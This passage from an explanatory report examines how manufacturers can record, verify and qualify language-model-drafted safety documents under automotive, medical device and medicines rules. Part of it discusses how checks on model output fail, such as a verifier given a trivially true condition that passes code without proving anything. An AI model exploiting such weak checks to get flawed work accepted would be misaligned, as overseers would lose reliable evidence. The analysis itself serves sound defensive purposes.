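Storing only hashes works well for controlled documents such as the alarm specification, as long as the company archives old revisions outside the search index. Model responses often exist nowhere else, so a hash alone is a poor record of them. For confidential prompts and responses, encryption is probably the best compromise. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key and put only its hash and a few basic details in the chain. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and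 check the decrypted texts against their hashes.

### Deletion and retention

Data protection law can require a company to delete part of its audit trail. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can often ask them to erase it. The right to erasure doesn't apply where another law requires the company to keep the data, as product rules do for some records.

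Deleting text from inside a chained entry would break the chain. The company can avoid this by including only the text's hash in the chain and storing the text elsewhere. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain and add an entry recording who deleted it, when and why. If the text was easy to guess, the remaining hash may still count as personal data.

Destroying the key to an encrypted text makes every copy unreadable, including backups. In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates the key for each event. They warn that deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key still exists. By the same logic, anyone with the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so a manufacturer that expects erasure requests should probably give every record its own random key. According to their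 paper, whether destroying a key satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining metadata reveals.

A routine deletion schedule can also destroy evidence. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. The pump's fault was discovered after five months. If the manufacturer had classed its traces as operational logs, the search results would already have been deleted. The trace behind any approved artifact therefore belongs with the compliance records.

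### Zero-retention contracts and retired models

Some providers offer *zero-retention* contracts, under which they don't store prompts or responses after answering a request. This lowers the risk of a leak at the provider, but it also removes the one copy that the manufacturer can't alter. Under such a contract, Dai and colleagues couldn't have checked their 708 calls. The provider's bill may still show the number of calls. The manufacturer can still keep its own copies, preferably through a gateway run by a separate team that deposits the hashes outside the company every day.

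Evidence also disappears when a provider retires a model, because nobody can run a counterfactual replay with that model anymore. A company that stored only hashes may then have neither the original response nor access to the model that produced it.

When a provider announces a retirement date for a model, the manufacturer should check that it has the full text behind every artifact still in use, and finish any investigation that needs the model. It could also rerun its highest-risk requirements through the model several times and store the results, so that a later investigator at least knows how much the output varied.

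## What vehicle safety standards require

The rules for a product determine what this evidence must show and how long the manufacturer must keep it. Carmakers develop electronics and software under ISO 26262, the international standard for *functional safety*, which means avoiding unreasonable risk when such systems malfunction. The standard grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The current edition of Part 8 (ISO, 2018) has no separate rules for language models, so a model that drafts requirements or tests falls under clause 11, on confidence in the use of software tools, as a compiler does.

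### Tool impact, error detection and confidence level

Clause 11 classifies each use of a tool separately, so a company may have to classify the same model several times. The classification begins with *tool impact* (TI). *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* (Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch) reduces this to two questions, whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product and whether it could stop the company from noticing an existing fault. The use is TI1 if both answers are no, and TI2 otherwise.

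*Tool error detection* (TD) is the company's confidence that its process will prevent or catch wrong output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything else TD3. The two ratings together give the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the company can use the tool without qualifying it. At TCL2 or TCL3 it has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is suitable for that use.

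Specialists explain ISO 26262's tool confidence levels (TCLs) in opposite ways. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, treats the level as the confidence required of a tool, which is low for TCL1. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* treats it as the confidence the company already has in the tool, which is high for TCL1. Both interpretations lead to the same decision about qualification.

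The table does not include the quality of the model, so replacing a poor model with an excellent one leaves the level unchanged. The classification assumes that the tool will sometimes fail, and it depends on what the failure could do and who would catch it. This suits language models quite well, because nobody can rule out errors in their drafts.

### The same braking tests with weak and strong checks

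Suppose a carmaker uses a hosted model to write test scripts for automatic emergency braking. (The carmaker, its checks and all figures in this example are invented.) One script drives a simulated car at 40 km/h toward a stationary one and reports a pass if the car stops without a collision. This use is TI2 because a wrong script can miss a fault in the braking software, even though the scripts never run in a vehicle and so can't introduce a fault into one.

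To find the TD rating, Wildmoser and colleagues list the ways a tool's output could be wrong, then look for a step in the process that would catch each error. The carmaker could apply this method to two processes. In the weaker process, the model reviews its own scripts, and an engineer reads them quickly and runs them. In the stronger one, an engineer first lists the required tests, speeds and pass limits directly from the regulation, without seeing the model's work. An ordinary program then compares every script with that list. Finally, a test bench runs each script on deliberately broken braking software, and the script must report a failure.

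| Possible failure | Weak process | Strong process |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out the pedestrian test | Nothing in the other scripts looks wrong (TD3) | The program finds no script for that entry in the list (TD1) |
| It sets the speed to 30 km/h instead of 40 | The engineer may notice (TD2) | The program compares the speeds (TD1) |
| It accepts a collision at 10 km/h | The engineer may notice (TD2) | The program compares the pass limits (TD1) |
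| It reads the brake command instead of the car's actual speed | The script runs and reports a pass (TD3) | The script wrongly passes software that brakes too late, which exposes the error (TD1) |

The worst rating in each column should count, because one undetected failure is enough to hide a fault. The carmaker has to qualify the model under the weak process, which gives TCL3, but not under the strong process, which gives TCL1, even though the model and the scripts could be identical in both.

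An assessor could dispute these ratings. Siemens calls TD subjective and considers TD1 hard for a tool vendor to claim without solid evidence. The comparison program needs its own classification, because it can hide a fault by wrongly reporting a match.

### Records behind a claim of error detection

The rating of TD1 rests on several factual claims, and an auditor can ask for evidence of each:

| Claim | Record that supports it |
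|---|---|
| The checks covered every script in use | A hash of each approved script, stored with its check results |
| The list of required tests is independent of the model | Who wrote it, when, and from which edition of the regulation |
| The scripts detect faulty braking software | The version of each broken build and the result of each run |
| The comparison program still works as it did at the assessment | Its version, its configuration and the results of its own tests |
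| Engineers catch what the programs miss | Drafts before and after review, and results on errors planted to test the reviewers |

The last row matters most where a check depends on human attention. Reviewers who caught all of 59 planted errors could still be missing about 5% of such errors, by the same calculation as for runs without a failure. Combining two checks helps only if they fail independently. A reviewer and a program that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If both relied on the same outdated pass limit, they would miss that error every time, as the script did in the pump run.

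Clause 11 requires the company to identify the tool, its configuration and the environment it runs in, but doesn't require a log of prompts. *LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (Urribarri, 2025), a talk about qualifying compilers, adds known issues, inputs and outputs, and expected behavior under abnormal conditions. Most of this would fit in a run manifest. A prompt template is arguably part of the configuration, so the company should control its versions. Logging each prompt remains the company's choice, but without those logs it will struggle to explain an error that got past the checks, or to add that kind of error to its list of errors.

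### The four qualification methods and a hosted model

If the checks are too weak for TD1, the company must choose among four qualification methods. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, Bagnara's slides list validation and development under a safety standard as highly recommended, and the other two methods as recommended. The ratings are reversed at ASIL A and B, according to the compiler company TASKING. Each method depends on the tool staying the same long enough for the evidence to remain valid.

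*Increased confidence from use* relies on a tool's track record. Iskande explains in *ISO 26262 Essentials* that the company has to show that it used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable cases and under similar conditions. Suzuki found that a hosted model's behavior can change from one day to the next, which can invalidate its track record. A thousand good scripts from March may therefore be little evidence that a script written in October is good.

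*Evaluation of the tool development process* would require the provider to show an assessor how it builds, tests and changes the model. A carmaker can ask for this in a contract, but the major developers keep their training data secret. A good general development process also wouldn't show that the model writes reliable braking tests.

*Validation of the software tool* means testing it against a specification of what it should do. Bagnara says this testing must take place in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration used in production. That is almost impossible with a rented model, because the provider controls the configuration. Siemens also rejects claims that a tool's qualification covers future versions, since any change may require a new assessment.

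A carmaker that runs an open model on its own server can freeze the configuration, but it still needs a specification to validate the model against. For a compiler, the definition of the programming language is the specification, and Bagnara estimates that validating a compiler takes tens of thousands of tests. No comparable document defines the right answer to "Write the tests for emergency braking", so the carmaker would have to narrow the task until it could define a right answer.

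*Development in accordance with a safety standard* would require evidence that the provider built the model under ISO 26262 or a similar standard. Providers train general-purpose models for many uses at once, and it is hard to see how they could produce that evidence afterwards. Siemens also considers this method indirect, because people don't always follow the documented process.

None of the four qualification methods works well for a hosted model. The usual advice for any tool is to rely on error detection first. The software company itemis, for example, recommends using it as far as possible and qualifying only what remains.

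### Whether to qualify the workflow or the checkers

A company could treat the prompt templates, search index, model, checks and reviewers as one tool. It would run tasks with known answers through this workflow and count the errors that remain in the final output. The main advantage is that the test can reveal faults in how the parts interact, such as an outdated document that causes both the model and its checker to make errors. The test also works for artifacts that no program can check fully, such as hazard analyses.

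One objection to testing a tool within a particular workflow is that the result applies only to that workflow. Siemens raises this objection to vendors who certify tools as part of a fixed design flow, where even a slight deviation from the flow voids the certification. With a hosted model, rerunning a set of reference tasks every day would catch some changes to the model, but not all of them.

The alternative is to qualify only the deterministic programs that check the model's work. A commenter on Iskande's article describes a similar approach, validating a tool's output instead of the tool. The commenter says that the next edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety, may make this option more explicit.

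Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE along these lines. It works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java from a list of requirements, using only a restricted part of the language.
2. Ordinary software converts the code into formal models and generates the input for three verification tools.
3. Dafny checks the conditions that must hold before and after each transition between operating modes. FDR4 looks for situations in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever. Isabelle proves that certain properties always hold and that every mode has a way forward.
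4. A further check rejects any result where Dafny or Isabelle passed the code because it had nothing to prove.
5. FORGE turns each failure into a correction prompt that points to the relevant code, and the model revises its draft.

The researchers tried FORGE on a ground robot (23 requirements), the safety controller of an underwater vehicle (51) and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (81). None of the 30 programs generated in a single attempt without feedback passed. With feedback, all 15 runs passed after two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the language model saw compiler errors and problems in extracting the formal models, but not the results of the three verification tools. All 15 ended with a program that at least one tool rejected.

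In the first result, all ten single attempts for the ground robot contained a clash with the reserved word "clock", and all ten for the chemical detector failed to compile. These errors are real obstacles, but they show little about whether the controllers would have behaved dangerously. The comparison with hidden results is stronger evidence for the verification tools, but the runs stopped as soon as the visible checks passed, so they had one or two rounds instead of two or three.

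The tools caught different problems. In the runs with hidden results, only Dafny rejected the final program in six cases, and only Isabelle did in two. But some rejections concerned harmless code. For example, Isabelle rejected an empty final mode in the chemical detector, which Dafny and FDR4 accepted and which caused no problem in the Java program.

FORGE also shows how a checker can fail. An early version gave Dafny a condition to prove that was always true, so Dafny reported success without establishing anything about the code. The conversion from Java is another weak point, because a valid proof describes the wrong program if the formal model doesn't mean the same as the code. The conversion scripts are about 9,000 lines long, and nobody has yet qualified them. Wei and colleagues say their system produces evidence for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

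For controller code, qualifying the checkers still seems the better plan, because the carmaker can freeze their versions while the model changes. But *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), a paper on train control data, warns that a checker can't stop an error if nobody has formalized the rule it breaks. The paper proposes a log that pairs each of the model's suggestions with the checker's result, and calls this the basic record for tool qualification under the railway standard EN 50716. The carmaker could keep the same kind of log for its braking tests. A hazard analysis has no such checker, so the carmaker has to validate the workflow or have engineers do the analysis themselves and only use the model's draft for comparison.

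### Trace links, versions and independent review

A TCL1 rating exempts the carmaker from qualifying the model, but the scripts still have to meet the same rules as any other safety artifact. Part 8 also covers configuration management, change management, verification and documentation. The carmaker must be able to identify the exact version of each script, show which requirement it tests, and assess what a later change to the script or the requirement would affect.

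The links between requirements, code and tests often become outdated. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, describes how companies keep them in spreadsheets or separate databases, where nothing warns engineers that a link no longer matches after they rename requirements, move code or rewrite tests. For each requirement, ReqToCode instead generates a small piece of code that the program and its tests must refer to. If someone marks a requirement as obsolete, the build shows a warning. If someone removes it, the build fails until an engineer fixes every reference.

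For the braking tests, a script that refers to a deleted requirement would no longer compile, but one that refers to the right requirement and tests the wrong speed would. The method proves only that a link exists, so someone still has to judge whether the test is any good. Schlathölter illustrates the method with a generic example.

ISO 26262 also requires *confirmation measures*, which are reviews of important documents, an audit of the process and an assessment of the safety achieved. The people who carry these out must be independent of the authors, to a degree that rises with the ASIL. Bagnara includes an independent review of the tool classification. A second prompt to the same model wouldn't provide that independence. In their Meta-STPA tool, Tetteh and colleagues instruct the model never to present an analysis as ready for certification.

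Siemens advises buyers to check that a tool vendor will keep its validation evidence for 20 years after release, which is probably far longer than a hosted model will remain available.

### Cybersecurity, software updates and AI in the vehicle

Other vehicle rules add to these duties, though most do not address drafting tools. UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to manage cybersecurity from development until after sale, including risks from suppliers and service providers. A company that provides a hosted model is arguably such a service provider, because prompts may contain unpublished designs and a manipulated model could suggest vulnerable code.

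ISO/SAE 21434 explains how to organize that work. The current edition (ISO, 2021) prescribes no specific technology but, according to the consultancy Model Engineering Solutions, requires organizations to manage their development tools and provide evidence about them. A second edition is in preparation. Krzeszewski (2025), in *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd Edition*, expected no change in scope or structure and said related projects had delayed the new edition.

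Those projects have also moved slowly. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) expected the document on cybersecurity assurance levels in early 2026, but the version ISO (2026) issued in July was still a draft. ISO is also drafting technical specification 5112, which will give guidance on providing evidence in cybersecurity audits. That guidance could affect what auditors expect, but its published summary does not mention language models.

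UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to document which software versions belong to an approved vehicle system before and after an update, and to keep data for checking that the software is unaltered. These records can establish which braking software a car received, but not who or what wrote it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, concerns the safety of AI inside the vehicle, such as a network that recognizes pedestrians. Tools for developing that AI have to earn confidence as well, and Model Engineering Solutions considers clause 11 of ISO 26262 suitable for this. A model that only drafts tests for conventional braking software is outside its main subject. A new ISO report on measuring the safety of road vehicle AI, which DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* lists as begun in June 2026, also seems from its title to be about AI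 in the vehicle. (The EU AI Act largely leaves vehicles to their own approval rules.)

Automotive SPICE, which carmakers often use to assess their suppliers' development processes, requires trace links in both directions between requirements, design, code and verification. The training company Omnex (2026) notes that version 4.0 replaced "testing" with the broader term "verification", which includes reviews and inspections. A supplier can therefore count a review of a machine-written artifact as evidence if it kept a record of the review.

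ISO 26262 itself is being revised for a third edition. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on October 14, 2026, so voting should end in early January 2027. In July 2026, Omnex had expected the formal draft of the new edition in late 2027. The scope of the Part 8 draft still includes confidence in software tools and does not mention language models. UL Solutions (2024) described the planned AI changes as adapting Part 6, on software, to machine learning, which again suggests that they concern AI in the product more than AI that drafts documents.

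The published editions of these standards and regulations do not require manufacturers to log prompts. A carmaker that logs them does so based on its own judgment of what it will need to prove or investigate.

### What automotive pipelines record

Recent pipelines record the links between requirements and products better than they record the runs that created those products. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, 2026) describes a set of tools from the Technical University of Munich that turns requirements into vehicle software and tests. Petrovic and Knoll applied the tools to emergency braking under UN Regulation 152, the same kind of task as the invented example.

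One tool, RegulaRAG, converts the regulation into a graph that preserves its clause numbers, tables and cross-references. When it retrieves a clause about a test, it also retrieves the definitions and tolerances that the clause refers to. The language model then writes the test scenario using only this material, so an engineer can trace every speed or limit to its source clause or table. In a comparison covering all the regulation's emergency-braking scenarios, RegulaRAG scored 43% higher than the next best of six systems. It would help with the wrong pass limit in the invented example only if the company had loaded the right edition of the regulation.

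Between requirements and code, the pipeline produces intermediate models that engineers and programs can check. One is an *event chain*, which might run from detecting an object to calculating the time to collision, deciding to brake and sending a command to the brakes. Ordinary software generates the code that connects these components, while a language model writes the components themselves. Dividing the work this way can greatly increase the share of valid output. When older language models wrote a complicated model file directly, at most 20% of the files were valid, even after manual repair. All the files were valid when the language models used a simpler format that a program then converted. Valid files can still contain wrong values, so the researchers measured accuracy separately.

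A deterministic checker compares the event chain with safety rules, such as "detection before braking" or a time limit of 100 milliseconds. In three test scenarios, GPT-5 succeeded in up to 100% of checks and corrections, and two models that a company could run itself succeeded in 80 to 90%. However, a language model also translates the written safety guidelines into those rules. If the model leaves out a rule, the checker won't catch code that breaks it. The record should therefore show who approved each rule and which text it came from.

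Another experiment, with the older model GPT-4o, shows why exact prompts are worth keeping even though no standard requires them. The model turned requirements for a car's sensors into a simulation setup, and its first attempt was completely correct 80% of the time. When the researchers shuffled related requirements, this fell to 10%. A trace that listed the requirements but not their order would not show the cause of this drop. For scenarios with pedestrians, none of the setups was completely correct, even with ten attempts at each.

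FORGE records more of the path from requirement to proof, with trace files that link every requirement to the Java code, the extracted models and the verification results. A program checks for requirements without code and code without requirements. The link from requirements to code is the weakest, because the step that generates the code also lists the requirements each part implements. It is probably what Wang and colleagues call a declared link, while ordinary software records the later ones. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage check catches missing implementations but not incorrect ones.

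Petrovic and Knoll present their intermediate models as checkpoints but don't describe a protected log of prompts, model versions and approvals. A carmaker using this kind of pipeline would have to add such a log itself.

### Data recorders in the vehicle

Vehicles also keep their own records. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed and whether the driver braked. Cars with automated driving may also record when the system was in control. Investigators can use this data to establish that a car braked too late. To find out why the braking tests missed the problem, they need the development records: the script, its checks, the draft and the approval. They can match the vehicle's data to these records by software version number, which is one practical use of the register under Regulation 156.

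Sensor recordings from test benches resemble data from a vehicle, but they are part of the development evidence. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) examines whether open models can find and explain faults from text descriptions of such recordings. If a carmaker used a model this way to decide whether a braking test had passed, a wrong diagnosis could hide a fault in the vehicle. That use would also be TI2, and the carmaker would need evidence that something else would catch the model's mistakes.

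## What medical device and medicines rules require

A carmaker with strong checks can use a language model without qualifying it, but the pump manufacturer has no such exemption. Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at medical device companies, requires a company to validate the software in its quality system before first use. The company must validate the software again, as appropriate, after a change to the software or how it is used. The effort can match the risk, so good checks reduce the work of validation.

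Design control is part of the quality system, so the clause covers a pipeline that drafts requirements. It arguably also covers a public chatbot that an engineer uses in a browser, if its output ends up in the design file.

### Validating the pipeline for its intended use

FDA's Quality Management System Regulation took effect on February 2, 2026, making ISO 13485 part of US law with a few additions. It also ended an exemption that had kept reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews out of routine inspections. If the pump manufacturer audits its pipeline and notes that old revisions are still in the search index, an FDA inspector can now ask to see the audit report.

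FDA explains how much validation it expects in its guidance on computer software assurance, which it finalized in September 2025. The guidance covers software used in production or in the quality system, not software inside a device. For the pump pipeline, a company would work through it like this:

1. **State the intended use.** The pipeline drafts alarm requirements and tests from the specifications in force, for an engineer to review.
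2. **Judge the risk.** FDA considers the risk high if a failure of the software could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. A wrong alarm limit qualifies, while a badly chosen document title doesn't.
3. **Choose the tests.** For high-risk uses, testers usually follow a script with expected results. For other uses they can explore freely and try whatever they suspect will break.
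4. **Keep a record.** It should include the intended use, the risk decision, the tests, the problems found, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. FDA prefers logs and other data from the software itself to paper and screenshots.

This approach suits a language model fairly well, because the company only has to show that the pipeline is good enough for a particular job. A useful scripted test would load both revisions of the alarm specification and fail the pipeline if any draft gave 90 seconds.

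Validating after changes is harder, because a company that rents a model may not know that the provider has changed it. The company can ask for a contract term requiring notice of changes, and it can regularly repeat part of the original test. Neither measure would reveal every change, so the validation record should state which version the company tested, how it accessed the model and the dates of the tests.

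### Trace links that stop at the document

ISO 13485 also requires companies to label obsolete documents and prevent their unintended use. The pump's index labelled revision 3 as superseded, which meets the first requirement, but nothing stopped the pipeline from using it. The manufacturer had therefore probably broken the second requirement before the model generated any text.

Two more standards specify which links a device file must contain. IEC 62304, which covers the life cycle of medical device software, classifies software by the harm it could contribute to, from class A (no injury) to class C (death or serious injury). It requires links between system requirements, software requirements, tests and risk control measures. ISO 14971, which covers risk management, requires the company to trace each hazard through its analysis and evaluation, the measures against it and the remaining risk.

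For the pump, an engineer would start from the hazardous situation, in which a patient stops receiving a drug because the line is blocked. Links then lead to the alarm software, the ways it could fail, the requirement for an alarm, and the test of that requirement. In the faulty file, all of these links exist and connect the right items, but the requirement and the test both have the wrong limit.

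Neither standard explicitly requires a link from a requirement back to the model run that drafted it. IEC 62304 comes closest, because for class B and C software it requires the company to control any tools and settings that could affect the device's software, such as compiler versions. A prompt template that generates source code fits that description reasonably well. A template that drafts requirements is a harder case, because an engineer still has to turn the requirements into code.

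ISO 13485 also requires companies to keep records for at least the lifetime they have defined for the device, and never less than two years after its release. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep the technical documentation available for 10 years after they place the last device on the market, or 15 years for implants. If the manufacturer sells the pump until the end of 2037, it must keep the alarm requirement available until the end of 2047, more than 21 years after the run.

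The regulation doesn't name prompts or search results, so a company could argue that it may delete them earlier. Doing so would be unwise, because by the time of a complaint in 2045, the model that generated the document would have been unavailable for perhaps two decades, and the trace would be the only record of how the number got there.

### What a Part 11 audit trail leaves out

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. It dates from 1997 and applies to devices and medicines.

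The company must validate that the system consistently performs as intended and that users can recognize invalid or altered records. The system must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not hide earlier content, and the company must keep the trail for as long as the record. Each signature must belong to one person and show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval. It must also be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another.

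FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would generally not enforce Part 11's own requirements for validation and audit trails while it reconsidered them. It still enforces the underlying rules that require the records, so few companies treat the guidance as permission to skip validation or audit trails.

For the pump, a trail that meets Part 11 might look like this (the entries are invented):

```
2026-03-02 09:21:40  E-22  created   REQ-118, TST-118
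2026-03-02 09:34:12  E-22  modified  TST-118   reason: wording
2026-03-02 10:05:03  E-22  signed    REQ-118, TST-118   review
2026-03-02 15:47:29  Q-03  signed    REQ-118, TST-118   approval
```

An auditor can see who changed what and when, as the rule requires. But the first line is misleading, because the engineer only saved a text that a model had written. The search, the prompt and the model's response are not recorded because they came before 09:21, when the electronic record of the requirement was created. These four lines would be the same if the engineer had generated five drafts and saved the one that looked best.

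Part 11's language about operators dates from a time when it could be assumed that whoever typed a requirement had also thought of it. That assumption fails when a model drafts the text. A company can fix this by adding two fields to the first audit trail entry, one identifying the run that produced the text and one stating that a model drafted it. The entry should still include the engineer's name, since a model can't sign for anything.

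### ALCOA+ for a machine-written instruction

Medicines inspectors usually judge records by a set of principles known as ALCOA+. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. Companies developed the habit of applying them to laboratory results and batch records, but they work for generated text too. Suppose a tablet maker uses a model to draft its *master production record*, the approved recipe that workers follow for every batch. (The company and its figures are invented.) One step tells workers how long to blend the powders:

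| Principle | What an inspector might ask about the blending step |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Which run drafted it, and who accepted it? |
| Legible | Can people read the prompt and response without the vendor's software? |
| Contemporaneous | Did the pipeline log the run at the time, or did someone assemble the log before the inspection? |
| Original | Does the company still have the model's own draft, as well as the edited one? |
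| Accurate | Does the log match what the model received and wrote? |
| Complete | Does the file include the drafts that nobody used? |
| Consistent | Do the times in the pipeline and the signing system agree? |
| Enduring | Will the file outlast the model and the contract with its provider? |
| Available | Can the company produce it while the inspector is in the building? |

A log can be "accurate" even when the instruction it records is wrong. If the model wrote "15 minutes" for a mixing step and the log contains "15 minutes", the log is accurate. But if the company's own studies show that the powders need 25 minutes to mix evenly, workers will be following a wrong instruction.

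Regulators are adding a tenth principle, that records be traceable, and calling the expanded set ALCOA++. According to GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates*, the glossary in a draft revision of the EU's chapter on documentation defines ALCOA++, audit trails, metadata and raw data.

### The revision of Annex 11

The EU's rules for computer systems in medicines manufacturing are in an annex to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the version in force, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, whether to build in an audit trail of all relevant changes and deletions. A company could therefore decide that a low-risk system doesn't need one. Companies must document the reason for each relevant change or deletion.

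The proposed revision is far more detailed, at 19 pages instead of four and a half. McGhee (2026) reports these page counts in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarizing a talk by Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector who works on the revision. GMP Insiders list secure, tamper-evident audit trails linked to users among the revision's requirements, as well as periodic reviews of each system. A plain text prompt log that the pipeline's developers can edit would be hard to defend under these requirements.

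The draft also does not distinguish between on-premises and cloud systems. In Alstrup's example, inspectors at a large pharmaceutical company found that nobody had validated a critical system, because the company had relied on its cloud vendor's assurances. The vendor then refused to deal with the auditors, and the approval of a medicine was delayed by four months. A company that rents a language model could face the same problem, so it should settle what the provider will show an inspector before signing the contract.

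### Annex 22 and identical answers

In July 2025 European regulators proposed a separate annex for AI, *Annex 22*. The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. The draft covers models used in *critical* applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that don't learn during use and always give identical outputs for identical inputs. It therefore excludes generative AI and language models from its scope and says companies should not use them in critical applications. Companies could use them in non-critical applications if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

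The draft's exclusion of language models doesn't follow from the requirement for identical outputs. Suzuki's experiments show that a company with its own server can make a language model give byte-identical answers, but the draft would still exclude that model.

The draft also does not make clear when using a model to write a document counts as critical. Its examples are models that predict or classify, such as one that accepts or rejects a product. A blending time in a master production record affects every tablet, but only through the person who approves the text and the workers who follow it, so a company could argue that the impact is indirect. An inspector could reply that the impact is direct because workers must follow the document word for word. McGhee reports that the term has confused reviewers, and that the drafters may replace it with wording about high-impact uses where errors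 are hard to detect.

That would bring the annex close to the tool classification in ISO 26262, which asks carmakers the same two questions.

### The case for keeping language models out

McGhee reports that Alstrup's main concern is that language models generate false statements that sound confident and tend to produce an answer even when they lack the information. Having a person check every answer may not solve this, because people become less attentive when the output they review is usually right.

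Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, adds a more technical argument, although he thinks the ban matters less than both sides suppose. The draft requires several controls for any model in a critical use, and he finds four of them hard to apply to a language model from an outside provider:

- **Independent test data.** The company must show that the developers never used the test cases in training. It can't show this for a model whose training data it has never seen.
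- **Explanations.** The system should record which features of the input led to a result. A language model that explains itself only writes more text, which may not match how it reached the answer.
- **Confidence scores.** The system should log how confident the model is and mark doubtful cases as undecided. A language model can assign a high probability to a false statement.
- **Change control.** The company must evaluate every change to the model. It can't evaluate a change that it doesn't know about.

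A company can avoid the fourth difficulty by running an open model itself, and a contract could reduce it for a hosted model. The company can partly avoid the first by writing new test cases after the model's release. The confidence problem is harder to solve, because a model given an outdated passage can have very high confidence in the wrong limit.

An exclusion is also easy to inspect. Under a risk-based rule, inspectors would have to judge whether each company's safeguards are good enough, and the technology changes faster than their training.

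### The case for a rule based on risk

Many commenters want regulators to judge how language models are used instead of the technology itself. ISPE, a professional association for pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow the models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use on the basis of risk. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, describes opposition to a categorical ban as one of the main themes of the consultation.

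Drapeau argues that drug makers already validate processes that vary. A laboratory test that uses living cells never gives exactly the same result twice, so companies set limits on the variation and monitor it. People vary even more, and companies manage this with training, procedures and named responsibilities.

The comparison with people is weak because one tired operator affects one shift, whereas a flawed model can put the same error into every procedure at every site within a day. But this argument is about scale and detection, and it applies equally to a deterministic model. If 15 minutes is wrong, a model that writes it every time is more dangerous than one that sometimes writes 25, because the inconsistency gives someone a reason to check.

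For this reason, the impact and detectability of errors seem a better basis than repeatability for deciding where a language model can be used. A company could use one to draft a blending instruction if a program checks the blending time against the validated range and a qualified person approves the result. It shouldn't release a batch on the model's output alone, even if the same input always produces the same output. Long documents such as risk assessments are harder to judge, because nobody can say how likely a reviewer is to notice an omission.

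FDA has already taken a risk-based approach to AI that supports decisions about drugs. Its draft guidance of January 2025, which Drapeau cites, sets out seven steps for companies to assess whether a model is credible for a defined use. The guidance excludes routine tasks such as drafting a submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety or drug quality, so for generated documents it is more useful as a method than as a set of requirements.

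### Where the text stands

The consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, and also covered the revisions of Annex 11 and the documentation chapter (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025). EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on Annex 22 in notes on a meeting with industry, while McGhee gives 5,600. The larger figure may include comments on all three drafts, since Paris reports about 2,900 on Annex 11 alone.

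By the spring, the regulators were openly considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to replace the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models with one based on impact and on how companies can reduce the risk. According to McGhee, the options under discussion are to keep the ban, allow language models under human oversight, or allow them with technical safeguards.

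EMA then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafters. In *Good manufacturing practice*, the page announcing the event, the agency asked how reliably safeguards can stop invented data, what happens when safeguards fail, how a manufacturer can audit safeguards that someone else operates, and whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

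EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker for each of the six topics, all from industry associations. The drafters also invited academics and regulators, but the main presentations came from the side that wants the ban lifted, which is a reason to read the promised workshop report with some care.

EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending final texts of both annexes and the documentation chapter to the European Commission, which must then publish them. Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, and PIC/S had announced no adoption by November 12. The inspectors had scheduled another meeting for November 25 and 26. The exclusion is therefore still a non-binding proposal, and the final version may be less strict. A company designing a pipeline now would be wise to keep records that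 could satisfy a risk-based rule, because it would need most of them for non-critical uses anyway.

### The Purolea warning letter

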